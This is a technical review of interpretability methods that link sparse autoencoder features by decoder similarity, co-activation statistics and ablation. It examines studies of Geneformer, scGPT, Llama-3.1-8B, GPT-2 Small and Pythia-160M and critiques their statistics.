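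The hypothesis could still be true, since the pairwise products seem to capture something. Testing it would require showing that the angle between two features predicts how they interact, and that this still holds with a different SAE. This would be hard to show because OrtSAE and BatchTopK give very different nearest-neighbour angles for the same layer of the same model.

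## Grouping features by when they activate together

Co-activation measures compare features by when they fire, which decoder directions don't show. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, notes which features are active at each position, and looks for pairs that fire together more often than expected by chance. Most of this work looks for groups of features, but researchers have also used co-activation to look for circuits, which are harder to find.

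### From counts to scores

Suppose that features A and B fire on the following numbers of tokens, out of 10,000:

| | B active | B inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A active | 50 | 150 |
| A inactive | 50 | 9,750 |

Conditional co-activation is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. If A is active on 200 tokens, B on 100, and both on 50, then $P(B \mid A) = 50/200 = 0.25$ and $P(A \mid B) = 50/100 = 0.5$.

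Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers usually apply it to activation strengths, but it also works on plain on/off values:

$$\frac{P(A,B) - P(A)P(B)}{\sqrt{P(A)(1-P(A))\,P(B)(1-P(B))}} = \frac{0.005 - 0.0002}{\sqrt{0.0196 \times 0.0099}} \approx 0.34.$$

PMI compares the observed rate of co-activation with the rate for independent features:

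$$\log_2\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)P(B)} = \log_2\frac{0.005}{0.02 \times 0.01} = \log_2 25 \approx 4.64.$$

Independent features would share 2 tokens on average, and these share 50, which is 25 times as many.

The three scores can disagree badly about which pairs are most closely related. Here is the same pair next to a very common one and a very rare one, again out of 10,000 tokens:

| Tokens for each feature | Shared tokens | Conditional co-activation | Pearson | PMI |
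|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 200 and 100 | 50 | 0.25 or 0.50 | 0.34 | 4.64 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.29 |

PMI ranks the rare pair far higher because of one shared token, which could easily be a coincidence. PMI also can't exceed $-\log_2$ of the more common feature's firing rate, because two features can't fire together on more tokens than the rarer one fires on. If a feature fires on half of all tokens, its PMI with any other feature is at most 1, even if the two always fire together.

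### Direct and indirect dependence

All of these scores look at two features at a time, so they can't distinguish a pair that is linked directly from a pair that merely has a third feature in common. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, deal with this by fitting an Ising model, which physicists originally used to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

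$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ accounts for what the pair does beyond that, and rearranging the formula shows what it means:

$$\ln \frac{p(s_i = 1 \mid \text{rest})}{p(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big).$$

$J_{ij}$ measures how much feature $j$ helps predict feature $i$ once we know the state of every other feature. If $J_{ij}$ is zero, the two features are independent given the rest.

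For example, suppose feature T marks legal text, and A and B are two otherwise unrelated legal terms.

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T active | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| T inactive | 10 | 290 | 290 | 8,410 |
| All tokens | 260 | 540 | 540 | 8,660 |

Over all tokens, A and B fire together about four times as often as expected by chance (PMI 2.02). But they fire independently of each other both within legal text, where each fires on half the tokens, and outside it, where each fires on one token in 30. An Ising model of A, B and the legal-text feature T therefore gives A and B a coupling of exactly 0 and couples each of them to T at 0.84.

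This works only because the dictionary includes T, the feature for legal text. Without it, the Ising model would be fitted to the bottom row using only A and B, and their coupling would be 0.51. Bhalla and colleagues motivate the method partly by the case where a hidden variable such as topic connects two features. The Ising model can remove that connection only if other features in the dictionary serve as proxies for the hidden variable.

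Negative couplings can also indicate that features belong to the same group. For example, a corpus of 4 million tokens might have a general weekday feature that fires on 56,000 tokens and a feature for each day that fires on 8,000 of those, with no two day features firing on the same token. The Monday and Tuesday features belong together, but their conditional co-activation is 0 and their Pearson correlation is −0.002, which makes them look unrelated. Two unrelated features this rare would share only about 16 tokens across the whole corpus. Among the weekday tokens, however, two independent features of this size would share about 1,140, so an overlap of zero is much further from what chance predicts. A model that conditions on the weekday feature can detect this difference and should give the pair a strongly negative coupling.

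Bhalla and colleagues use the term "tiling" when each feature covers one patch of a larger structure. When features tile a structure and rarely overlap, their couplings $J$ should be negative. If two features instead span a plane together and both fire on every point of it, their coupling should be positive. The researchers therefore cluster features by the absolute value of $J$, so that strong negative couplings count as much as strong positive ones.

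The signs of the couplings may be misleading in TopK SAEs. Once $k$ features are on, all the others must be off, which pushes couplings downwards whatever the features mean. The theorem that links zero couplings to conditional independence also assumes that every on/off pattern is possible, which isn't true in a TopK SAE. BatchTopK SAEs should be less affected, because the number of active features can vary between inputs.

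### Modules in Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov used PMI to group the features of the two single-cell models. For each layer of Geneformer, he counted co-activations over about 4 million positions, treating a feature as active if it was among the 32 that the TopK rule kept. He linked two features if their PMI was significantly higher than in shuffled data (p < 0.001). He then applied Leiden clustering, which divides a graph into communities with many links inside them and few between them.

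This gave 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers (6 to 12 per layer) and 76 across scGPT's 12 layers (5 to 7 per layer). In Geneformer, between 96.0% and 99.5% of each layer's working features belonged to a module. Many of the modules make biological sense. Layer 0's six modules include one for the cell cycle and DNA replication, one for immune signalling, and one for metabolism, while the modules at layer 11 are about broader processes such as cell differentiation and stress response.

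Decoder directions showed almost none of this. Kendiukhov projected them onto a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together, and got structureless clouds. He also compared decoder cosines for feature pairs within a module and pairs from different modules. The averages differed by only 0.075 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both sets of cosines are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen within-module pair has the higher cosine only about 52% of the time.

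So decoder cosine can't recover these modules, but the result is weaker evidence about close pairs. Given the small average cosines in these dictionaries, a d of 0.075 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.003. In a module of 600 features, about four close neighbours per feature at a cosine of 0.5 would produce that gap if all other cosines were the same inside and outside the module. The days and months that Engels and colleagues found by clustering decoders were small groups of this kind, and they would barely change an average over whole modules.

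How much the modules themselves mean is also debatable. Their high coverage is nearly trivial, although Kendiukhov calls it "not a trivial result". If the significance level applies separately to each of the 10.6 million pairs in a Geneformer layer, about 10,600 links would pass by chance, or 4.6 per feature. If these false links were spread randomly across features, they alone would leave only about 1% of features unconnected, and Leiden clustering would assign the rest to communities.

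The graphs contain far more links than chance would produce. Layer 0 has 446,324 links, over 40 times the expected number of false ones. But its six modules contain at least 1.74 million pairs of features, so at most about a quarter of those pairs are linked. Being in the same module is therefore a much looser relation than firing together.

Between 95% and 98.5% of the features that match nothing in the biological databases share a module with features that do, but Kendiukhov notes that with so few modules this "may be nearly unavoidable". He also suggests that the two models have similar numbers of modules because biology determines how many programs there are. This suggestion calls for similar caution, because he ran the clustering at the same resolution setting for both models, and that setting influences the number of modules.

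The biological labels are better evidence, but they aren't independent of the co-activation counts. Each input position is a gene, so two features that fire at the same positions respond to the same genes. Kendiukhov labels a feature by looking up the 20 genes that activate it most, so features that often co-activate will tend to get similar labels.

### Links across layers

Decoder similarity and co-activation seem to differ even more across layers. Only 2 to 3% of Geneformer features had a decoder match (a cosine above 0.7) in the next layer. But 97.4% to 99.8% had a PMI above 3 with at least one feature in a later layer, which Kendiukhov calls an information highway.

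These figures cover different distances between layers. The decoder matches are between adjacent layers, while the PMI links run from layer 0 to 5, from 5 to 11 and from 11 to 17. Comparing them over similar distances widens the gap, because decoder matches get rarer as layers get further apart. Of the features in layer 0, 1.5% had a decoder match in layer 4 and 0.5% had one in layer 6, while 98.4% had a PMI link to layer 5.

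The two criteria also differ in how hard they are to meet. A PMI of 3 means that two features fire together eight times as often as chance predicts, and a feature needs only one such partner out of about 4,600 to qualify. Two features of average frequency won't reach this threshold by chance. Each fires on about 3,470 of the 500,000 sampled positions, so they would share about 24 positions by chance and need to share more than 190.

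Chance matches are more likely when the later feature is rare. If it fires on fewer than 18 positions, a single shared position puts its PMI with an average feature above 3. A feature that fires on 10 positions has about a 7% chance of sharing one with an average feature, so if the later layer had 50 features that rare, an average feature would have a 97% chance of passing by luck. How often this happened depends on how many rare features there were and whether the method excluded them.

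The strongest links involve rare features. The highest PMI at any layer pair was 11.10, and the ceiling on PMI means that a value this high is possible only if both features fire on fewer than 230 of the 500,000 positions. Each feature's highest PMI averaged about 6.7, close to the ceiling of 7.2 for a feature of average frequency. This could reflect very strong relations between layers, but taking the maximum over thousands of candidates also favours partners that fire only a few times and coincide by chance.

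Features don't always meet the threshold, though. In scGPT, what Kendiukhov calls downstream connectivity fell from 95.7% between layers 0 and 4 to 62.9% between layers 8 and 11. He interprets this as the model narrowing the flow of information towards its output. The drop might also reflect firing rates, since a feature that is active on more than an eighth of positions cannot have a PMI above 3 with any other feature.

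Even if every link were statistically reliable, that wouldn't show that information flows along it. The two layers process the same gene in the same cell, so a feature for mitosis genes at layer 0 will fire together with a feature for mitosis genes at layer 17 even if the later one gets its information by another route. If two separately trained networks were run on the same cells, many features in one could have a high PMI with features in the other, although no information passes between the networks.

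This matters for the most appealing examples in the atlas. A feature for the regulation of mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth, has a PMI of 9.55 with a later feature for autophagy, the recycling of cell components. Kendiukhov notes that this matches a known signalling pathway. But the direction of the link comes from the order of the layers, and the genes involved in the two processes may just appear in similar contexts. His own test of regulation is discouraging. He gave Geneformer data from cells in which researchers had suppressed a particular gene. The suppression altered at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors tested (proteins that switch other genes on or off) produced responses specific to their known targets.

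### Recovering concept manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues compare co-activation with decoder cosine similarity more directly, on groups of features that represent one continuous concept, such as temperature or colour. They argue that decoder cosine similarity is unreliable for grouping these features. Features that jointly span a plane may be orthogonal, and features that cover separate stretches of a curve may also point in different directions.

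The first experiment uses artificial data in which the right groups are known. The data comes from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Each of the 48 shapes lies in its own randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point is the sum of one point from each of four randomly selected shapes, plus a little noise. The TopK SAEs trained on this data have 512 features, and the number active at a time ranges from 3 to 25 across the SAEs.

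SAEs with few active features used the same features for unrelated shapes, while those with many active features represented each shape with many redundant ones, which the paper calls dilution. Small sets of features reconstructed individual shapes best when about four features were active at a time. The Ising couplings separated the shapes most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active features, where features of the same shape formed clear blocks in the matrix $J$. Grouping features by these couplings reproduced the original shapes without any labels.

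This shows that the method can recover groups, but not that it can separate direct from indirect dependence. The benchmark selects the four shapes at random, so no two of them tend to occur together. In real text, concepts that share a topic do tend to occur together, which is the reason to use an Ising model.

The researchers then trained several types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. None of them represented a concept compactly. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some features that fire on years with a particular final digit and others that carry information about the decade.

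The paper compares five measures for grouping such features. It takes the three leading features for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature) and scores every pair by decoder cosine, conditional co-activation, Pearson correlation, PMI and Ising coupling. Ising coupling and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not recover them. The paper does not say whether PMI did.

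Nine features make 36 pairs, and only nine of those are within a group. The paper presents the result as a picture of the five matrices instead of a score. The concepts are also easy to tell apart by context, since text about colour codes rarely mentions Tuesday. Success here doesn't show that conditional co-activation could separate similar concepts, such as days and months.

The way the researchers selected features may also have biased the comparison against decoder cosine. Elsewhere in the paper, they pick features for a concept one at a time, choosing the decoder direction that explains the most of what earlier choices left unexplained. A direction close to one already chosen explains little of the remainder, so this procedure tends to avoid similar directions. If they chose the nine features in the same way, they had already excluded many of the pairs that decoder cosine would have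 grouped correctly.

Pearson correlation's failure is harder to explain. Bhalla and colleagues say the features in such a group are united by when they fire, not by their directions, but Pearson correlation is also computed from activations. A plausible reason is that it takes into account how strongly the features activate. Two features that peak at different temperatures may both be active at 60 degrees, but as the temperature rises, one gets stronger while the other gets weaker.

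Applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They call recovering groups this way possible but unreliable, because many features respond to several things at once and blur the pattern of couplings. Diluted groups also have a mix of positive and negative couplings, which makes their boundaries harder to find. The researchers separately show that moving Llama's activations along some of these curves changes its output smoothly. Because they found those curves from labelled prompts, this is evidence that the concepts affect the output, but not evidence about the links between features.

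### Co-activation in language-model circuits

O'Neill and Bui made an early attempt to identify circuits from co-activation, using attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They trained an SAE with 200 features on the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, using only ten short texts. They then reduced each head's output to a single code, the index of its most active feature.

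One task was to complete sentences like "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", where the answer is "Sam". In the contrasting examples, a third person does the giving, so neither name is clearly right. For every pair of heads, the method counts the combinations of codes that occur in the first kind of sentence but never in the second. It keeps the half of the pairs with the highest counts and selects the heads that appear most often in them.

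This produces a list of heads, although O'Neill and Bui call it edge-level identification. The arrows in their circuit diagrams run by default from every head in one layer to every head in the next. Their methods matched or beat three established ones on nearly every test of how well they recovered circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They ran in seconds, while one of the established methods took hours.

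They also tested one selected set of 40 heads by replacing the activations of all the other heads with those from corrupted sentences. The model's preference for the right name was then 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the intact model and −2.23 when they instead kept 40 heads chosen at random from the rest. So the selected heads are enough for the task, although the hand-made circuit scored higher, at 4.11, with only 26 heads. They had also chosen the cut-off that best matched the known circuit, which isn't possible for a new task.

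The contrasting sentences probably explain much of this success. They share a topic, a length and nearly all their words with the originals, so comparing the two sets excludes codes that depend only on those things. Changing one name is a small experiment on the input that removes many common causes that would confound a count over ordinary text.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group SAE features that activate together within a single prompt. Their prompts to Gemma 2 2B give three examples, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and then ask for the capital of another country. At each layer, they keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token. They link two features in adjacent layers if the Pearson correlation of their activations across the prompt's tokens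 is above 0.9. After dropping features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treat each connected set as a component.

A correlation of 0.9 is often easy to reach in a prompt of about 30 tokens. If two features fire only on the word "China" in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, regardless of how strongly each one fires or what else they respond to in other prompts. In practice, the rule mostly joins features that fire on the same few tokens. This also explains how Pearson correlation can work here after failing on Llama. Here it joins features in neighbouring layers that respond to the same word, whereas the Llama features covered different parts of one concept within a layer.

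The researchers then set one component's features to zero and strengthened another component, for example replacing China with Nigeria, to see whether the model would answer the altered question. They tried replacing the concept (the country or word), the relation (such as capital or currency), and both together.

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
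| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75% on the country task. Groups of features therefore control the answer better than individual features. A comparison with groups of the same size chosen by another method, such as decoder cosine between layers, would be more informative.

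The components were also fairly specific. Removing those for country facts left accuracy on the verb task at 100% and reduced it to 93% on translation, but removing the verb components lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks. The process isn't fully automatic, because Deng and colleagues chose which components stood for which concept partly by hand, and for some tasks they merged several. They couldn't rely on written descriptions of the features, since none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

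These interventions show that the components affect the output, but they don't test the links between features within a component. Each intervention changes all of a component's features at once, across all the layers it covers, so the result would be the same whether each feature drives the next or all of them respond separately to the word "China".

### Common causes, direction and sign

A common cause is the most general explanation for co-activation without an edge. Conditioning on other features helps only if the dictionary contains the cause, but the cause may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or at an earlier token. Conditioning can also make independent features dependent. In the "and" circuit described earlier, $t$ fires exactly when both $u$ and $v$ are active. Even if $u$ and $v$ are independent, they are never active together among the inputs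 where $t$ is off, so an Ising model of all three features would give $u$ and $v$ a negative coupling although neither affects the other.

PMI, Pearson correlation and Ising couplings are the same in both directions, but conditional co-activation can differ depending on which feature is conditioned on. In the first table, $P(A \mid B)$ is twice $P(B \mid A)$ only because A fires twice as often as B. The ratio of these conditional probabilities always equals the ratio of the two firing rates, so it contains no information about which feature influences the other.

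The sign of an effect is also hard to infer from co-activation. Monday and Tuesday features may never fire together even if neither suppresses the other. A feature can also suppress another and still always fire alongside it. Suppose $t$ and $u$ both fire on all legal text and nowhere else. Legal text raises the pre-activation of $t$ by 3, and $u$ lowers it by 1, so $t$ fires with strength 2. The PMI of the two features is as high as their firing rate allows, yet removing $u$ would raise the strength of $t$ to 3.

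GPT-2 Small has components that behave somewhat like this. The heads that O'Neill and Bui selected include two that earlier research had found make the correct name less likely. The co-occurrence counts correctly include these two heads in the circuit, but don't distinguish them from the heads that make the correct name more likely.

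## Ablation tests of decoder similarity and co-activation

An ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activation and measures what changes downstream. Unlike a decoder cosine or a co-activation count, it can show whether one feature raises, lowers, or has no effect on another's activation. Ablation takes far more compute, so it matters whether the other two measures identify the same edges.

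### Ablating MLP features in Pythia-160M

Droste and colleagues make the most direct comparison between decoder cosines and ablation. They study how layer 8 of Pythia-160M changes the residual stream, using TopK SAEs on the stream after layer 7, on the output of layer 8's MLP, and on the stream after layer 8. They group features from these SAEs into triples: a state feature $s$ already in the stream, an update feature $u$ that the MLP adds, and a target feature $t$ active in the stream afterwards. The idea is that $s$ and $u$ jointly produce $t$.

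Each SAE has 33,024 features, which makes about 36 trillion possible triples, so the researchers narrow them down with activation statistics. They run the model on 20 million tokens and store the 64 most active features at each token. To find which targets the MLP affects, they encode the stream after layer 8 twice, once as it is and once with the MLP's output subtracted. At each token they keep the triples with the largest product of the state's activation, the update's activation and the change in the target. They then prune further and set minimum counts for how often the features fire together, which leaves 262,735 of 199 million candidates.

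Each remaining triple gets an interaction score:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[h_t]}{\operatorname{std}(h_t)} .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid s,u]$ is the target's average activation on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active. Suppose $t$ averages 0.1 over all tokens, 0.5 where $s$ is active, 0.7 where $u$ is active and 3.1 where both are, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is $(3.1 - 0.5 - 0.7 + 0.1)/0.5 = 4$. The score would be 0 if the average with both active were 1.1, which is the overall average of 0.1 plus the separate increases of 0.4 and 0.6.

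This score only measures co-activation, so the last step is an intervention. On tokens where $s$ and $u$ are both active, the researchers subtract $u$'s contribution from the MLP output, encode the altered stream, and measure how much the target's average activation changes. They call the effect strong if the change is at least two of the target's standard deviations in either direction. Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had strong effects.

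Among the strong triples, 33,550 (88.0%) had a state–target cosine and an update–target cosine that were both below 0.7. A search for similar decoders at that threshold would have missed them all, and a threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. But a high cosine between update and target was a good sign when it occurred:

| Update–target cosine | Triples | Strong effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
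| 0.7 or above | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,644 | 1,622 | 61.3% |
| Below 0.5 | 256,880 | 34,249 | 13.3% |

Droste and colleagues think the high success rate confirms the findings of Laptev and colleagues, who match features by decoder cosine. But the triples at 0.7 or above account for only 5.9% of the strong effects.

The yield was low partly because there were only 3,211 of those triples. Even if all of them had been strong, they would have made up only 8.4% of the total. A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also very high. In the model's 768 dimensions, the cosines of random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so even 0.4 is eleven standard deviations from zero. Most strong triples had a state–target cosine near zero but a moderate update–target cosine. Ranking the triples by cosine would use that information, which a threshold discards.

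### What this ablation can detect

The state feature $s$ plays a smaller part in this experiment than the word "triple" suggests. The researchers remove $u$, not $s$, when they measure $t$. They then encode the altered stream with no attention or MLP layer in between, so the removal changes the target's pre-activation by exactly $-h_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$, the write-and-read product of the direct path. The state feature can still influence the result, because $u$ may fire more strongly when $s$ is present, or other contributions may keep $t$ above the TopK cut-off. But to show a joint effect, the researchers would have to compare the effect of removing $u$ when $s$ is present with the effect when $s$ is absent.

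Of the 4,575 strong triples with at least one cosine of 0.7 or above, 2,321 qualify only because the state resembles the target, a relation the ablation did not test. Counting only the relation it did test, between update and target, raises the share of strong triples that the threshold missed from 88.0% to 94.1%.

It also suggests that $e_t \cdot d_u$ multiplied by the average activation of $u$ would be a better baseline. Droste and colleagues don't try this. Their result shows that decoder cosine is a poor guide to direct effects, but not how well the weights would predict those effects when used properly.

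If the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, as the formula suggests, the threshold of two standard deviations is low for a feature that is usually off. An average feature in these SAEs fires on 0.3% of tokens. If it always fired with the same strength, two standard deviations would be only 11% of that strength. A strongly active update feature could cause a change that large even if its direction overlapped only modestly with the target's.

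The number of strong triples may also be much larger than the number of edges, because the same update and target can appear in many triples with different state features. If 40 state features often accompany the pair, one direct edge could be counted 40 times. The percentages describe only the 0.13% of candidates selected by activation statistics.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the state feature before layer 8 and measured the update feature in the MLP's output, so the effect had to pass through the layer's computation. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 3,765 (91.9%) had a strong effect, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. A rare feature can move that far just by switching off, as one that fires with constant strength on one token in 1,650 would. This experiment is the paper's best evidence for edges that the model computes, but the paper doesn't compare the decoder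 cosines of those pairs, so we can't tell whether similarity would have found them.

### A better result in Gemma

Decoder cosine did much better in Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues used pretrained SAEs at layers 21 and 22 and had 231,198 triples after filtering. They ablated only the 30,000 with the highest interaction scores, and 12,139 of these (40.5%) had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%.

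They then ranked the triples by update–target cosine and found that the top 30,000 included 8,278 of the known strong triples, or 68.2%. The top 30,000 by state–target cosine included only 13.8% of them. If these rankings covered all 231,198 triples, 30,000 random ones would have included about 13.0%. Update–target cosine was therefore about five times better than chance, while state–target cosine was hardly better than chance, which makes sense for an ablation that leaves the state feature alone.

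This comparison is fairer to cosine than a fixed threshold, because both methods make the same number of predictions. The choice of triples may still have put cosine at a disadvantage. The interaction score is zero when an update feature writes the target regardless of the state and fires independently of it, so selecting triples by this score tends to leave out the direct writes that cosine is best at finding. Nobody ablated the remaining 201,198 triples, so 68.2% is not the share of all strong effects that cosine would recover. The model, layers, SAEs and selection all differ from the Pythia experiment, and any of these differences could explain the better result.

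### Matches that never fire

In Pythia, 957 of the 3,211 triples with a high update–target cosine did not have a strong effect. One possible reason is that the target's encoder barely responds to the direction that the update feature writes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines a related failure in a toy model whose true features are known. It tests whether an SAE feature is the same as a true feature, so it doesn't provide direct evidence about edges.

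The toy network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The audit matches each of the 22 to the feature with the closest decoder direction in an SAE with 128 features. It then presents the true feature on its own and removes the matched SAE feature. Specificity is the drop in the network's output for the true feature divided by the average change in the other outputs, so it is high when the removal affects the intended output and little else.

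In a good SAE, with 4 features active at a time, 2 of the 22 matched features never fired when the true feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, with 13 active at a time, this happened for 17 of the 22. The abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the features that pass a standard cosine threshold of 0.90. That can't be right, because only about 11% of the 22 (two or three features) passed the threshold in the poor SAE. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the others were also bad matches by cosine.

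In a rerun with tighter control over random variation, all 22 features in the good SAE passed the threshold, but 2 of their matches never fired. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed and 3 of their matches never fired. These five matches had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, so raising the threshold would hardly have helped.

All five matches failed because the toy network stores some pairs of features as opposite directions along one axis. The SAE learns a single feature for the axis, which fires for one member of the pair and stays off for the other. Because the audit ignores the sign of the cosine, it matches this SAE feature to both. The signed cosine for the failed matches would have been close to −1, so they would not have been counted as the same feature. The rerun mostly shows the problem with ignoring the sign, but matches can also fail for other reasons. When the same code ran on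 Windows, another feature just passed the threshold with a cosine of 0.924, but its match never fired because TopK never selected it.

In the original run, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657 across both SAEs, so cosine accounted for about 43% of the variance. Some of that correlation may reflect the difference between a good SAE and a poor one. In the rerun, among matches that fired, the correlation was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the poor one. Cosine may therefore be less reliable when the SAE is poor, but each figure comes from about 20 matches in a single training run.

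The audit also applied the method to an SAE on GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Only 7 had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. These matches are too few to estimate a failure rate.

The opposite pairs also show a limit of ablation. Removing one of the silent SAE features had no effect, but forcing it to a negative value raised the true feature's output with a specificity of 310. Ablation did not reveal the direction's influence on the output because the feature was already at zero, and removing a feature can only have an effect on inputs where it fires.

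### Tracing edges through Geneformer

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) used ablation to trace effects across many layers of Geneformer. He ablated the 30 features with the richest biological labels at each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15, one at a time, in 200 cells from a leukaemia cell line. Each time, he subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream, ran the remaining layers, and compared the activation of every SAE feature in later layers with its activation in the intact model. Subtracting only this contribution leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the error doesn't distort the comparison.

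The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by a standard deviation. An edge requires $|d|$ above 0.5 and a change in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. Kendiukhov appears to divide by the standard deviation of the change, in which case $d$ measures an effect's consistency rather than its size. An average change of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005 gives a $d$ of 2, while an average change of 1 with a standard deviation of 4 gives 0.25.

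Tracing all 120 features took 7.5 hours and produced a graph of 52,116 edges. At that speed, ablating every working feature in the atlas would take about seven months.

The results suggest that decoder similarity is a poor way to find connections between distant layers. In Kendiukhov's atlas, no layer-0 feature has a decoder cosine above 0.7 with any feature at layer 12 or later. Yet the 30 ablated layer-0 features had an average of 58 edges each to layer 17, so a search at that threshold would have missed all of these roughly 1,740 edges.

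In the usual sense of the word, 80.1% of Geneformer's edges are excitatory, although Kendiukhov calls them inhibitory. He uses "inhibitory" for cases where ablating the source feature lowers the target, which means the source was raising it. For example, ablating a layer-0 feature for DNA repair weakened a layer-1 feature for the response to DNA damage ($d = -1.87$). His explanation, that later features depend on earlier ones, also fits the usual meaning of "excitatory".

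The remaining fifth may include some real suppression, but the TopK rule could also produce such edges. If activations were measured after TopK, then whenever the ablation pushes one feature out of the top 32, another takes its place, and the new feature's activation rises from zero even if the ablated feature never suppressed it.

The edge counts are also inconsistent. The paper lists 73,769 edges from layer 0, 41,684 from layer 5, 30,981 from layer 11 and 18,438 from layer 15, for a total of 164,872, but the combined graph has 52,116. Kendiukhov describes the combined graph as the union of all significant edges, and an edge can't start at two layers, so the totals should agree. The scGPT results have the same discrepancy, with 102,547 edges by layer and 31,380 in the combined graph.

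A limit of 50 edges from each source feature to each later layer would explain both totals, since it would allow at most 55,500 edges in Geneformer and 31,500 in scGPT. The paper doesn't mention such a limit. If the combined graph contains only the strongest edges, figures like the 80.1% may not hold for the weaker ones.

An edge in this graph can also be indirect. In a version of the experiment with SAEs trained on several tissues, ablating a layer-0 feature for DNA damage weakened a similar feature at layer 5 ($d = -3.84$), and ablating the layer-5 feature weakened one for cell division at layer 17 ($d = -2.66$). Ablating the layer-0 feature also weakened the layer-17 feature ($d = -2.30$), which Kendiukhov interprets as a "skip connection" that bypasses layer 5. But the layer-5 feature could also change during that ablation, so the whole effect could have passed through it. Ablating the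 layer-0 feature while holding the layer-5 feature at its original value would show whether any of the effect bypasses that feature.

These edges describe what happens in Geneformer and scGPT, which may differ from what happens in a cell. Kendiukhov used them to predict whether suppressing one gene would raise or lower the expression of others. The predictions were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

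### Does co-activation predict the edges?

Kendiukhov compares the traced edges with the PMI links from the atlas and concludes that the agreement "validates both methods". Between 90.6% and 94.8% of the features that responded to an ablation were also at the receiving end of a PMI link. But nearly every working feature was at the receiving end of a PMI link, so random features would have done just as well:

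| Layers | Features that responded to ablation | Working features with a PMI link | Overlap expected by chance | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,113 | 4,101 of 4,576 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 996 | 4,369 of 4,598 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 881 | 4,205 of 4,580 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The overlap expected by chance is the number of features with a PMI link divided by the number of working features. At layers 0 to 5, the reported overlap is a point higher than the expected 89.6%, but the overlap for 1,113 randomly chosen features would typically fall within about 1.6 points of that figure. In the other two rows, the reported overlap is slightly below what chance would give.

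The comparison couldn't test the edges because, according to Kendiukhov, none of the ablated features were source features of the PMI links, so no edge could appear in both graphs. Similarly, if two airports both have flights to nearly every city in a country, that overlap doesn't show whether their busiest routes go to the same cities.

The lack of shared sources is odd, because 4,604 of the 4,608 layer 0 features in Kendiukhov's atlas have PMI links to layer 5. At least 26 of the 30 ablated features must therefore have such links, so the comparison probably used a smaller selection of them. With the full set, one could rank the later features by their PMI with each ablated feature and test whether the top ones respond more to the ablation. The published overlap is not evidence that they do, but they might well, because an ablation first changes the residual stream only at the positions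 where the feature fires, although attention can then carry the change to other positions.

### Redundancy and joint ablation

The tracing experiment covered only features with rich biological labels. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated all 4,065 layer-5 features that fired on at least 0.1% of positions, and measured the effects at layers 6, 11 and 17. This gave 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per feature. Eight features had no edges, and 72 had more than 1,000 each. The paper calls this a 27-fold increase over the 52,116 edges it attributes to 30 features, but those edges came from 120 features at four layers.

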